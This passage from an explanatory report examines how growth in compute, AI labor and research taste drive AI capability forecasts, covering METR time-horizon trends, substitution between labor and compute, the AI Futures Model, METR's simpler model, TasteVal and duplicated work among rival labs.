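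The lines flattened slightly at the top, possibly because of how Meta trained Llama. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were all trained on the same text, so the smaller ones had far more data for their size, and the three differed in how efficiently they used compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, using the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. This raised R² to 0.949. A curve that gradually flattens fits better, at 0.972, but it has an extra parameter, which always helps a fit.

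This is decent evidence that a power law describes how larger training runs lengthen the horizon when methods stay fixed. It doesn't test the other half of the model, in which experiment compute determines how fast methods improve. Both families also predate most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, so the slope may not apply to how labs now use additional compute.

The horizon scale itself is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

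If so, ε can't have been constant while models passed through the easy range. A forecaster who fits one slope to the whole history will overestimate how much more compute lengthens the horizon once it exceeds 30 minutes. A power law could still hold above that point, but with a lower slope.

### The delays from OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending through 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep rising at the 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. In their forecast, OpenAI's compute stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

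The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability comes seven years later than the trend implies, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes about two years later.

The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the progress that remains when it starts. If a milestone is n years away at the old growth rate, g_1, and growth then falls to g_2, the delay is

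n × (g_1/g_2 − 1)

If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away takes three years and arrives two years late, while one that was three years away arrives six years late. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth to any given length has to happen after the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried two changes to the model. Letting ε decline as compute grows, as in the curve that best fits the Llama and Qwen data, lengthens the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as an input, but still not AI researchers, has little effect. Halving the growth of compute then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

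The projected dates apply to OpenAI's plan, which is more than a year old. If OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic's models would have the longest horizon, so the world would reach a one-month horizon before OpenAI did. But the chip industry's capacity will eventually limit every lab. If recent growth rates continue, OpenAI and Anthropic could be using 80% of the world's compute by about the start of 2029. If a leading lab's compute then grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to between 10 and 11 months in the model. It would lengthen to about 18 months if the lab's compute grew 1.7-fold a year, the growth in new supply that Dean's figures imply once wafers become scarce.

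### Whether compute or labor limits research

The forecast fails if extra labor can make up for slower growth in compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a lab short of chips can compensate with more research labor, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits the result, and if σ is zero, the lab needs labor and compute in fixed proportions.

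Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four labs: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. A lab that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per employee as compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. How strongly it responds reveals σ:

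ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

L is the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. As compute became much cheaper, the labs used far more of it per employee, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. This suggests that labor can readily replace compute.

Larger models may need larger experiments, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a different measure of research compute, which was how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its current models. They calculated this by dividing research compute by training compute. When they added training compute to the regression, σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this measure, adding researchers without running more near-frontier experiments would achieve almost nothing extra.

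The two estimates have opposite implications for what happens once AI can do a researcher's job. If σ and λ/β are both above 1, AI could improve algorithms at an accelerating pace with a fixed number of chips. The estimates of λ/β in the first section range from 0.95 to 2.1, so that condition may or may not hold. If σ is below 1, the same acceleration would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that this kind of acceleration does not happen.

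The estimate near zero makes compute the bottleneck, but it does not support the forecast, because the forecast's model counts experiments in FLOP. If what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, a lab that increases its experiment compute and its training runs in the same proportion can run no more such experiments than before. As long as ideas get harder to find, algorithmic progress would then slow down even while R&D compute kept growing. Neither of Whitfill and Wu's specifications therefore supports the equation behind the forecast.

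The data can't show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Choosing a different ratio would hardly change the estimate of σ, but the assumption that the ratio never changed does affect it. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the regression's R² of 0.98 is weak evidence for the theory. The estimate of σ therefore depends on how headcount moved with wages and chip prices.

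Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many wages from job postings and similar sources. The estimate near zero stays close to or below zero in most of their checks, though it is 0.13 in one. The higher estimate is less stable, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. A value of 0.89 would make labor and compute weak complements.

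### METR's faster trend

Time horizons have since grown much faster than they did before 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, or tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier seven-month doubling time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

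The growth rate has changed more than the level. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 2019–2025 trend would reach a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A horizon of 27 hours is only a few months ahead of that at the old rate, and the newer tasks make an exact comparison impossible. Long horizons are also hard to measure. Earlier that year, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

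The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The author could not check whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the result.

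If the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth had stayed near 1, R&D compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year to produce the new trend, which it almost certainly didn't. In 2026, spending on compute was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so compute was growing roughly fivefold a year at Anthropic and fourfold at OpenAI. If R&D's share of compute stayed the same, the model would predict that the horizon doubles every five to six months. Faster growth in compute can therefore explain only part of the acceleration.

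Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation for some of the rest. Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI capability accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Labs had been spending very little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total compute. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. If that is right, the old ratio between horizon and compute could return after a temporary jump. METR's November update shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

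The other main explanation is that AI now does much of the research, which would damage the forecast more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data from the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

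Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of the pace through labor rules out the view that compute strictly limits research, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use in their main model. If that view were correct, more labor would have made little difference, because compute was not growing any faster than before. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, as AI labor becomes increasingly abundant relative to chips. He also attributes part of the acceleration to progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning.

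Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says much of the redacted material has more than one plausible interpretation. The acceleration is also harder to see in public models alone. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at those could see a steady pace apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

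AI time horizons seem to be shorter, and to grow more slowly, in everyday work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizon that benchmarks imply for the same models is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. The benchmark horizons are estimates, which Naam converted from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But if horizons grow more slowly on real research tasks, a one-month horizon on METR's tasks will be weaker evidence that transformative AI is near than it appears to be.

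METR's trend contradicts the constant ratio that Whitfill and colleagues used to convert compute into progress, at least for 2025 and 2026. Their claim that slower growth in compute delays progress can't be tested against this trend, because that growth hasn't slowed yet. But the trend does change which milestones a slowdown would affect. If a working month is about 167 hours, a model with a 27-hour horizon needs 2.6 more doublings to reach a one-month horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes until about September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the four-year delay disappears. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would follow in the autumn of 2028, so slower growth in compute from that year on could still delay it.

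## The AI Futures Model: experiments as a separate input at one leading lab

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker left AI labor out of their forecast, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI labor caused much of the recent acceleration. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, which created AI 2027, includes AI labor. It models one leading AI company and treats the company's coding labor and experiment compute as separate inputs to research.

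The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. The later milestones are an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete, and superintelligence (ASI). ASI means an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI base the effective compute requirement on the human brain, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues base it on METR's time horizon. They first simulate a world in which only people do the research, which shows how much effective compute corresponded to each horizon reached so far. They then extrapolate that relationship to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need. Forecasters disagree widely about this horizon, even within the project. At 80% reliability, Eli Lifland put the horizon at roughly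 130 years of human work and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at three years.

### From chips to algorithmic progress

The company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training runs, experiments and AI coders. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarized the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement. In the version below, A is again the level of algorithms, C is training compute and E is experiment compute.

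The calculation starts with coding labor, L. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the coding tasks, and the company assigns people and AI coders to the tasks where they help most. Extra work on one task makes up only slightly for missing work on another, so the tasks that AI can't do yet limit total coding labor.

Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company gets done, or its experiment throughput, X:

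X = [a (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The exponents, 0.5 for coding labor and 0.65 for experiment compute, reduce the gains from doing more at once. Doubling coding labor raises its contribution only 1.4-fold, and doubling experiment compute raises its contribution 1.6-fold. The weight a sets the relative importance of the two inputs.

The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. A value of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 + 0.155), or 0.87, which makes labor and compute slight complements. That lies between Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates, 2.58 and roughly zero. The following example gives both inputs equal weight at their starting levels, which is an invented assumption:

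| Change in inputs | Experiment throughput |
| --- | --- |
| 10 times the coding labor | 1.7 times |
| 10 times the experiment compute | 2.0 times |
| 10 times both | 3.7 times |
| 1,000 times the coding labor | 4.5 times |
| Unlimited coding labor | Nearly 90 times |

A shortage of chips therefore slows research long before stopping it. The maximum speedup to research from unlimited coding labor is very uncertain, and the project's 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times.

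Because throughput doesn't measure whether experiments are worth running, the model also includes research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of whoever remains.

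Algorithmic progress then follows the ideas production function from the first section, with taste times throughput as the research input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × taste × X

Effective compute is A × C, as before. Higher effective compute gives the company better AI coders and better taste, which raise A further. In most of the project's simulations, more of the progress toward general AI comes from A than from larger training runs.

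If the company's chips and coding labor stopped growing, taste could still improve. If taste grows as A^m, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β), so it rises over time when m is greater than β. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a taste-only singularity, and it occurred in 38% of their simulations with Lifland's parameters. Such a lab would speed up no matter which compute a forecaster counted. Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, get long delays from a compute slowdown because they assume nothing can substitute for experiment compute.

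### How much of the revision came from counting

The project's earlier timelines model, published with AI 2027, had labor as its only research input. Comparing the two models gives a rough idea of how much it matters to count experiment compute separately.

The comparison uses a slightly different milestone, the superhuman coder. This is an AI that is as productive as a company whose coders all match its best one, work 30 times faster and each have 30 copies. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model predicted this for January 2027 and the new one predicts it for December 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the five-year difference to four changes:

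| Change | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller speedup from AI that automates part of the research | About 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth of the company's compute and workforce | About 1 year |
| Other parameter updates, mostly to the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |

Adding experiment compute delays the milestone because extra coding labor helps less when chips for experiments are scarce.

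Only that one year comes from the choice of what to count. The slower growth in inputs is a new projection, which would also delay the date in a model that counted differently. The published breakdown does not separate compute from workforce, so compute's contribution is known only to be between one and two of the five years.

The largest change was a correction to the old model, which did not account for ideas getting harder to find. If AI doubled research productivity in that model, A would grow twice as fast forever. The old model also overestimated the help from AI systems that fall short of a superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from a bug in how the model interpolated between current AI and the milestone.

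Assumptions about the time horizon can move the Automated Coder's forecast date much further than experiment compute does. The date was 2029 with Kokotajlo's December 2025 parameters, under which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. If every doubling takes the same amount, the date moves to 2034. Kwa found that changing this one parameter could put the date anywhere from 2028 to 2049.

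### Fixed shares and other labs

In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader asked why the modeled company doesn't divide its compute optimally. With fixed shares, the company keeps the same split even when another would produce faster progress.

Brendan Halstead, one of the model's creators, replied that the team had given the problem little time because other choices seemed to matter more. The best split between experiments and training is also unclear. A company that wanted the highest possible effective compute at the end of the year should first spend everything on experiments and then switch all its chips to training at some point, but real companies don't work toward a single deadline.

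Halstead also considered an annual training budget:

training budget = company's chips × fraction in its training system × fraction of the year it trains

But the company would have to choose the last two factors together with its experiment compute, and the run would use whatever algorithms existed when it started. Halstead expected that moving a chip from running AI coders to experiments would change the rate of progress in the model, so the fixed split is probably not optimal.

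In the AI 2027 compute forecast, the leading company moves chips from training to experiments once AI can do the coding. Whether such a shift helps depends heavily on the starting split. Suppose A grows fivefold a year, research is limited entirely by experiment compute, and a lab moves half its training compute to experiments. Its next training run will be half as large, so A has to double relative to its old path to make up for the loss.

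With that forecast's 2026 split of 40% for training and 6% for experiments, research would become 2.6 times as fast and the lab would recover the loss in about three months. With Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI, roughly 10% for final runs and the rest for other R&D, recovery would take more than ten years. The calculation does not account for ideas getting harder to find, an effect that would make the shift less attractive in both cases.

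The equations leave out other labs' discoveries, so the company's A rises only through its own labor, experiments and taste. Rivals affect the forecast only indirectly, because the project fits the model to recent algorithmic progress, some of which the leading lab learned from others. If labs become more secretive, the forecast will be too fast, as will those of Davidson's model and GATE.

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 account only for duplicated effort within the company. Competition could also matter more than in AI 2027, since Kokotajlo does not expect any real company to have as large a lead as the fictional OpenBrain.

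### What a cut in R&D compute would do

A later post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a modified AI Futures Model to estimate how much progress would slow if one company lost 90% of its R&D compute. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. The estimate is that progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

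The post first changes how the model handles training. Multiplying A by C applies today's algorithms to every operation the company has ever performed in training, including those from years ago. In reality, a better algorithm helps only the training done after its discovery. The modified model therefore adds up effective compute as the company trains. With Z for effective compute and F for training FLOP per year,

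dZ/dt = A × F

The six-fold slowdown follows from a short calculation. When F is constant, Z eventually grows at the same rate as A. Call the slowdown N and compare the two companies at the same Z. The company with a tenth of the training FLOP must have algorithms 10/N times as good to have reached that level at its slower pace. Finding further improvements is then harder by a factor of (10/N)^β. If less experiment compute also makes research r times slower, the total slowdown is

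N = r × (10/N)^β, or N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

During takeoff, research in the model depends almost entirely on experiment compute, so r is about 10^0.65, or 4.5. If β is 0.5, N is 5.8, and values of β from 0.3 to 1 put N between 5.4 and 6.7. The real slowdown could be larger, because the model treats all training as one continuous run, but a company sometimes has to start over with a new design.

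This estimate is for an actual loss of compute. Miscounting a lab's R&D compute by the same factor would matter far less, because fitting the model to past progress largely offsets the error.

### METR's model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa wanted to know whether a simpler model would give a similar date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which he wrote in February 2026, uses eight. It drops the time horizon, research taste and the separate input for experiments. With H for the number of human researchers and f for the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, the model is

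dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (H/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets 100 times as much human attention. The fraction of tasks automated, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (A × C) increases, but never reaches 100%. The model uses the same C for research compute and training compute, which assumes a constant split between them.

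Kwa drew the parameters from ranges based on other models and conversations with people in the field. At the start of 2026, A grows fivefold a year and AI can do between a quarter and half of the research tasks. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of them in 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

Several assumptions are deliberately conservative. AI never automates everything, and the tasks it can't do limit the speedup as strictly as possible. One simplification makes the model less conservative by letting labor and compute replace each other a little more easily than in the AI Futures Model, so more compute can always raise output, even with a fixed workforce.

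The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The relative weight of labor and compute has little effect because both grow fast. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so raising automation from zero to 99% directly makes research only about 2.6 times as fast, and growth in compute has to provide much of the remaining speedup.

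Kwa's C grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then slows from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058, which is close to the AI Futures Model's projection. The early rate is closer to the growth of the world's chips than to the four- to fivefold growth of the leading labs in 2026.

In this model, compute growth of 2.6-fold a year would sustain growth in A of about 3.4-fold a year, and fourfold compute growth would sustain 5.4-fold, assuming the middle values of Kwa's ranges, a workforce that doubles every year and no further automation. Replacing the lab's growth rate with the industry's would slow the forecast progress without changing any equation. A lab can outgrow the industry for only a few years, so the industry's rate is the better choice for the 2030s.

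The two models have different structures but give similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and copied its compute projection for the years after 2030. He also could not test his model on data from before 2026, because AI had automated little research by then.

### The forecasts in 2026

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates earlier, and none of the stated reasons involved compute. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder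 needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The next update, in August, reduced the model's dependence on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, to which they give the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

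Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, so the gain over working without AI is 1. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. The full model allows for AI speeding up its own development and gives an earlier date. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post, the model's median with Kokotajlo's uplift estimates is October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

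All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. However, the starting estimate for uplift is weak. It relies partly on surveys of Anthropic employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and a METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

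The same reader reports that Kokotajlo's overall median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is November 2028. Of the project's milestones, this is probably the closest to transformative AI. Halstead is more cautious and gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, without governments slowing it down. As of late November 2026, the AI Futures Project had not published a later timelines update.

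The August version also simulates the leading model's training run explicitly, because a company has to train a model with new algorithms before it benefits from them. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The compute and workforce projections still date from December 2025. Halstead now expects more spending on data centers, so updated inputs would probably make the forecast dates earlier.

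### When AI chooses the experiments

Better research taste lets a lab learn more from the same experiment compute. Until October 2026, forecasters had to guess how fast AI's taste was improving. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining a model.

The AI being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt is the baseline. If an AI needs 20 hours to reach a score that the best human attempt reached in 40, it has a compute multiplier of 2.

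The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Doubling every three months means 16-fold growth a year, much faster than any lab's stock of chips is growing.

The multiplier measures time saved on one chip. This speedup is worth more than the same multiple of chips because a researcher can learn from each result before planning the next experiment. In the AI Futures Model, a lab limited by experiment compute would need about 3.6 times as much of it (2.3^(1/0.65)) to match a 2.3-fold gain in research taste. A forecaster who counts only R&D compute would miss this gain.

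Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's August parameters. In their trend, taste doubles every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about every 8 points in Kokotajlo's version. The faster rate raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance of superintelligence before 2030 rises from 46% to 69%.

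They call this a naive extrapolation. It holds only if the recent trend continues and carries over to the much larger experiments of leading labs, and if AI improves just as fast at choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal doesn't test. In real research, the scoring method is often hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks, the multiplier roughly halved, although this drop was not statistically significant. The multiplier fell by a similar proportion for both models they tested this way, so the experiment gives no reason to expect it to grow more slowly on messier problems.

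The quality of AI's final results relative to the experts' has also improved much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling only every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. AI has become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but the quality of what it produces with the full 40 hours has not risen nearly as fast. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component, though none of the experts' did either.

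Lifland had seen early results from the benchmark by August and slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. Kokotajlo's estimate was already higher, so he left it unchanged.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which algorithmic progress can sustain itself only if research effort rises by more than about 15% per point on the capabilities index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a rise of 9% per point, without counting improvement in the choice of experiments. With TasteVal's trend added, progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the range they consider plausible for the returns to better researchers, if AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the money, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments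 take more than about 30% of spending.

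## How the counts treat work that rival labs duplicate

The AI Futures Model leaves rivals' discoveries out of the leading lab's progress, while the Full Takeoff Model and GATE pool all the world's AI research. The models differ in how much they assume a second lab's experiments add to what the first lab has already learned.

Suppose four labs each use the same amount of compute for experiments. A forecaster who counts only the largest training run ignores these experiments and estimates algorithmic progress from a past trend. One who adds up the industry's research compute counts every lab's in full, even if all four ran the same experiments. One who counts only the leading lab's research compute leaves out the other three labs, even if they publish everything they find.

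### Three limiting cases

Suppose N labs of equal size split a total experiment compute of E, so each has E/N. In the ideas production function, the research input is experiment compute raised to the power λ. The amount of input that contributes to any one lab's algorithmic level, A, depends on how much the labs' work overlaps and what they share. The last column uses N = 4 and λ = 0.65, the exponent that the AI Futures Model applies to experiment compute.

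| Case | Research input | Relative to pooled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled: the labs work as one project | E^λ | 1 |
| Wholly duplicated: every lab runs the same experiments | (E/N)^λ | 0.41 |
| Independent and shared: the labs run different experiments and learn all the results at once | N × (E/N)^λ | 1.62 |

An industry total effectively assumes that labs pool their research, while a one-lab research count effectively assumes that they duplicate each other's work entirely. The one-lab count also fits labs that make different discoveries and keep them secret, because a secret discovery adds as little to the leader's A as a repeated one. The largest-run count fits none of these three cases, because its trend in A carries forward the mix of overlap and sharing from the years it covers.

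In the last row, four separate labs together get 62% more research input than a single project with the same compute, because N × (E/N)^λ equals N^(1−λ) × E^λ, which is larger than E^λ whenever λ is below 1. The formula applies the penalty for doing more research at once within each lab but not between labs, so splitting a large project removes part of the penalty. Whether splitting a real project could do the same depends on why the penalty exists.

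### Why more research at once yields less

Economists call the penalty "stepping on toes". Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, attribute it to duplicated effort, whether accidental or deliberate. Two researchers who don't know about each other may find the same improvement to inkjet printers, or several firms may race to be first with a more powerful chip. If this is the whole explanation, splitting a project into four labs doesn't remove the penalty and may make it worse, since people in different companies know less about each other's work.

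Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, explain λ by the limits of parallel work. In their model, a company's software progress speeds up 2.8-fold if it gets 30 times as many researchers, and 5.5-fold if its existing researchers think 30 times as fast. Both changes add the same amount of labor, but adding researchers achieves less even if nobody repeats anyone else's work. Many steps in research have to wait for the result of an earlier one, and researchers in four separate labs would have to wait just as long.

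Splitting up helps only if the penalty comes from running a large organization, for example because approvals take longer and teams compete for the same chips. Even then, a merged project could copy the arrangement by setting up four autonomous teams that share their results. The independent case should therefore beat the pooled case only when the merged project is badly run.

Estimates of λ vary widely. Jones and Williams infer a lower bound from the return that industries earn on research:

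λ = return on R&D × R&D's share of output / productivity growth

With a return of 30%, a share of 2.2% and productivity growth of 1.25% a year, λ is about 0.5. But *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates and got an average of about 0.2. The result depends on how researchers measure the inputs, and there are signs of publication bias. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 for AI and say they know of no good evidence for the value.

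None of these estimates separates duplicated effort from the other causes, so λ could be 0.5 whether labs constantly repeat one another's work or never do.

### The delay from duplicated work

When experiment compute (E) grows at a steady rate, the ideas production function makes A proportional to E^(λ/β) in the long run. If N labs wholly duplicate one another's research, each lab's A is lower than a pooled project's by a factor of N^(λ/β). But A still grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, regardless of N. This follows from the model of Jones (1995), in which long-run growth depends only on parameters that economists usually take as given, such as population growth. A constant amount of duplication therefore delays the date when A reaches a given level without changing its growth rate.

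Rival labs also lose time because each trains its own model. Jones calls ideas "nonrivalrous" (one person's use doesn't prevent another's), but chips are not. Even if N labs shared every idea, each would have only its own chips for a training run, so the largest run would be 1/N the size of the one they could do together.

With g for the logarithmic growth rate of compute, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) × g. Dividing each loss by that rate converts it into time:

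delay from duplicated research = (λ/β) × ln N / [(1 + λ/β) × g]

delay from separate training runs = ln N / [(1 + λ/β) × g]

total delay = ln N / g

For four labs and a λ/β of 0.95, this gives:

| Delay compared with one pooled project | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 2.25-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wholly duplicated research | 0.49 years | 0.83 years |
| Separate training runs | 0.51 years | 0.88 years |
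| Total | 1 year | 1.7 years |

When N equal labs duplicate each other's work, each lags behind a single merged project by the time it takes a lab's compute to grow N-fold. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year, a lab with a quarter of the industry's compute is where the merged project would have been a year earlier. If compute grows more slowly, the lag is longer.

The ratio λ/β is very uncertain, but it cancels out of the total delay and only affects how that delay divides between research and training. The estimate of 0.95 comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and includes both researchers and compute as inputs. If compute is the only input, the paper's growth rates, about threefold a year for A and 3.7-fold for compute, give a ratio of 0.85. The two delays at fourfold growth would then be 0.46 and 0.54 years.

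Treating the industry as four equal labs is a fair approximation. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers had about 6.1 million H100e, of which OpenAI had 1.7 million. Merging all five would have given OpenAI 3.5 times as much compute, which equals 0.9 years of progress at fourfold annual growth if all five divide their compute in the same way.

These delays are relative to a hypothetical merged project. Constants fitted to past progress already include the usual duplication, so a forecast date changes only if the amount of overlap changes. Suppose four labs had shared everything until now, then stopped and could learn nothing more from each other. With a λ of 0.65, the growth of A would immediately drop from 3.7-fold to 1.7-fold a year, then gradually recover. After a year, each lab would be about 0.24 years behind the path it would otherwise have followed, half the eventual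 delay of 0.49 years.

In some models, duplication lowers the growth rate itself. In Gabrovski's *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (2018), firms choose research projects without knowing what their rivals have chosen, so several firms work on some projects and none work on others. When he fits the model to economic data, 39% of innovation is wasteful duplication and the economy grows two-thirds as fast as it would if firms coordinated. Growth comes from discoveries that open up new projects, so when nobody pursues a project, the economy also loses the discoveries that would have followed from it. In the model's equations, about a third of the available projects go untouched each period.

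Gabrovski's model has no counterpart to β, so ideas never get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is above zero, the projects a lab has missed are still there later, and they are easier than the ones it would otherwise have to attempt. A field with constant duplication can then grow at the same rate as one without it, but from a lower level. The permanent slowdown is therefore a serious possibility only if β is close to zero, which would put λ/β far above the existing estimates for AI.

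### How quickly labs match one another

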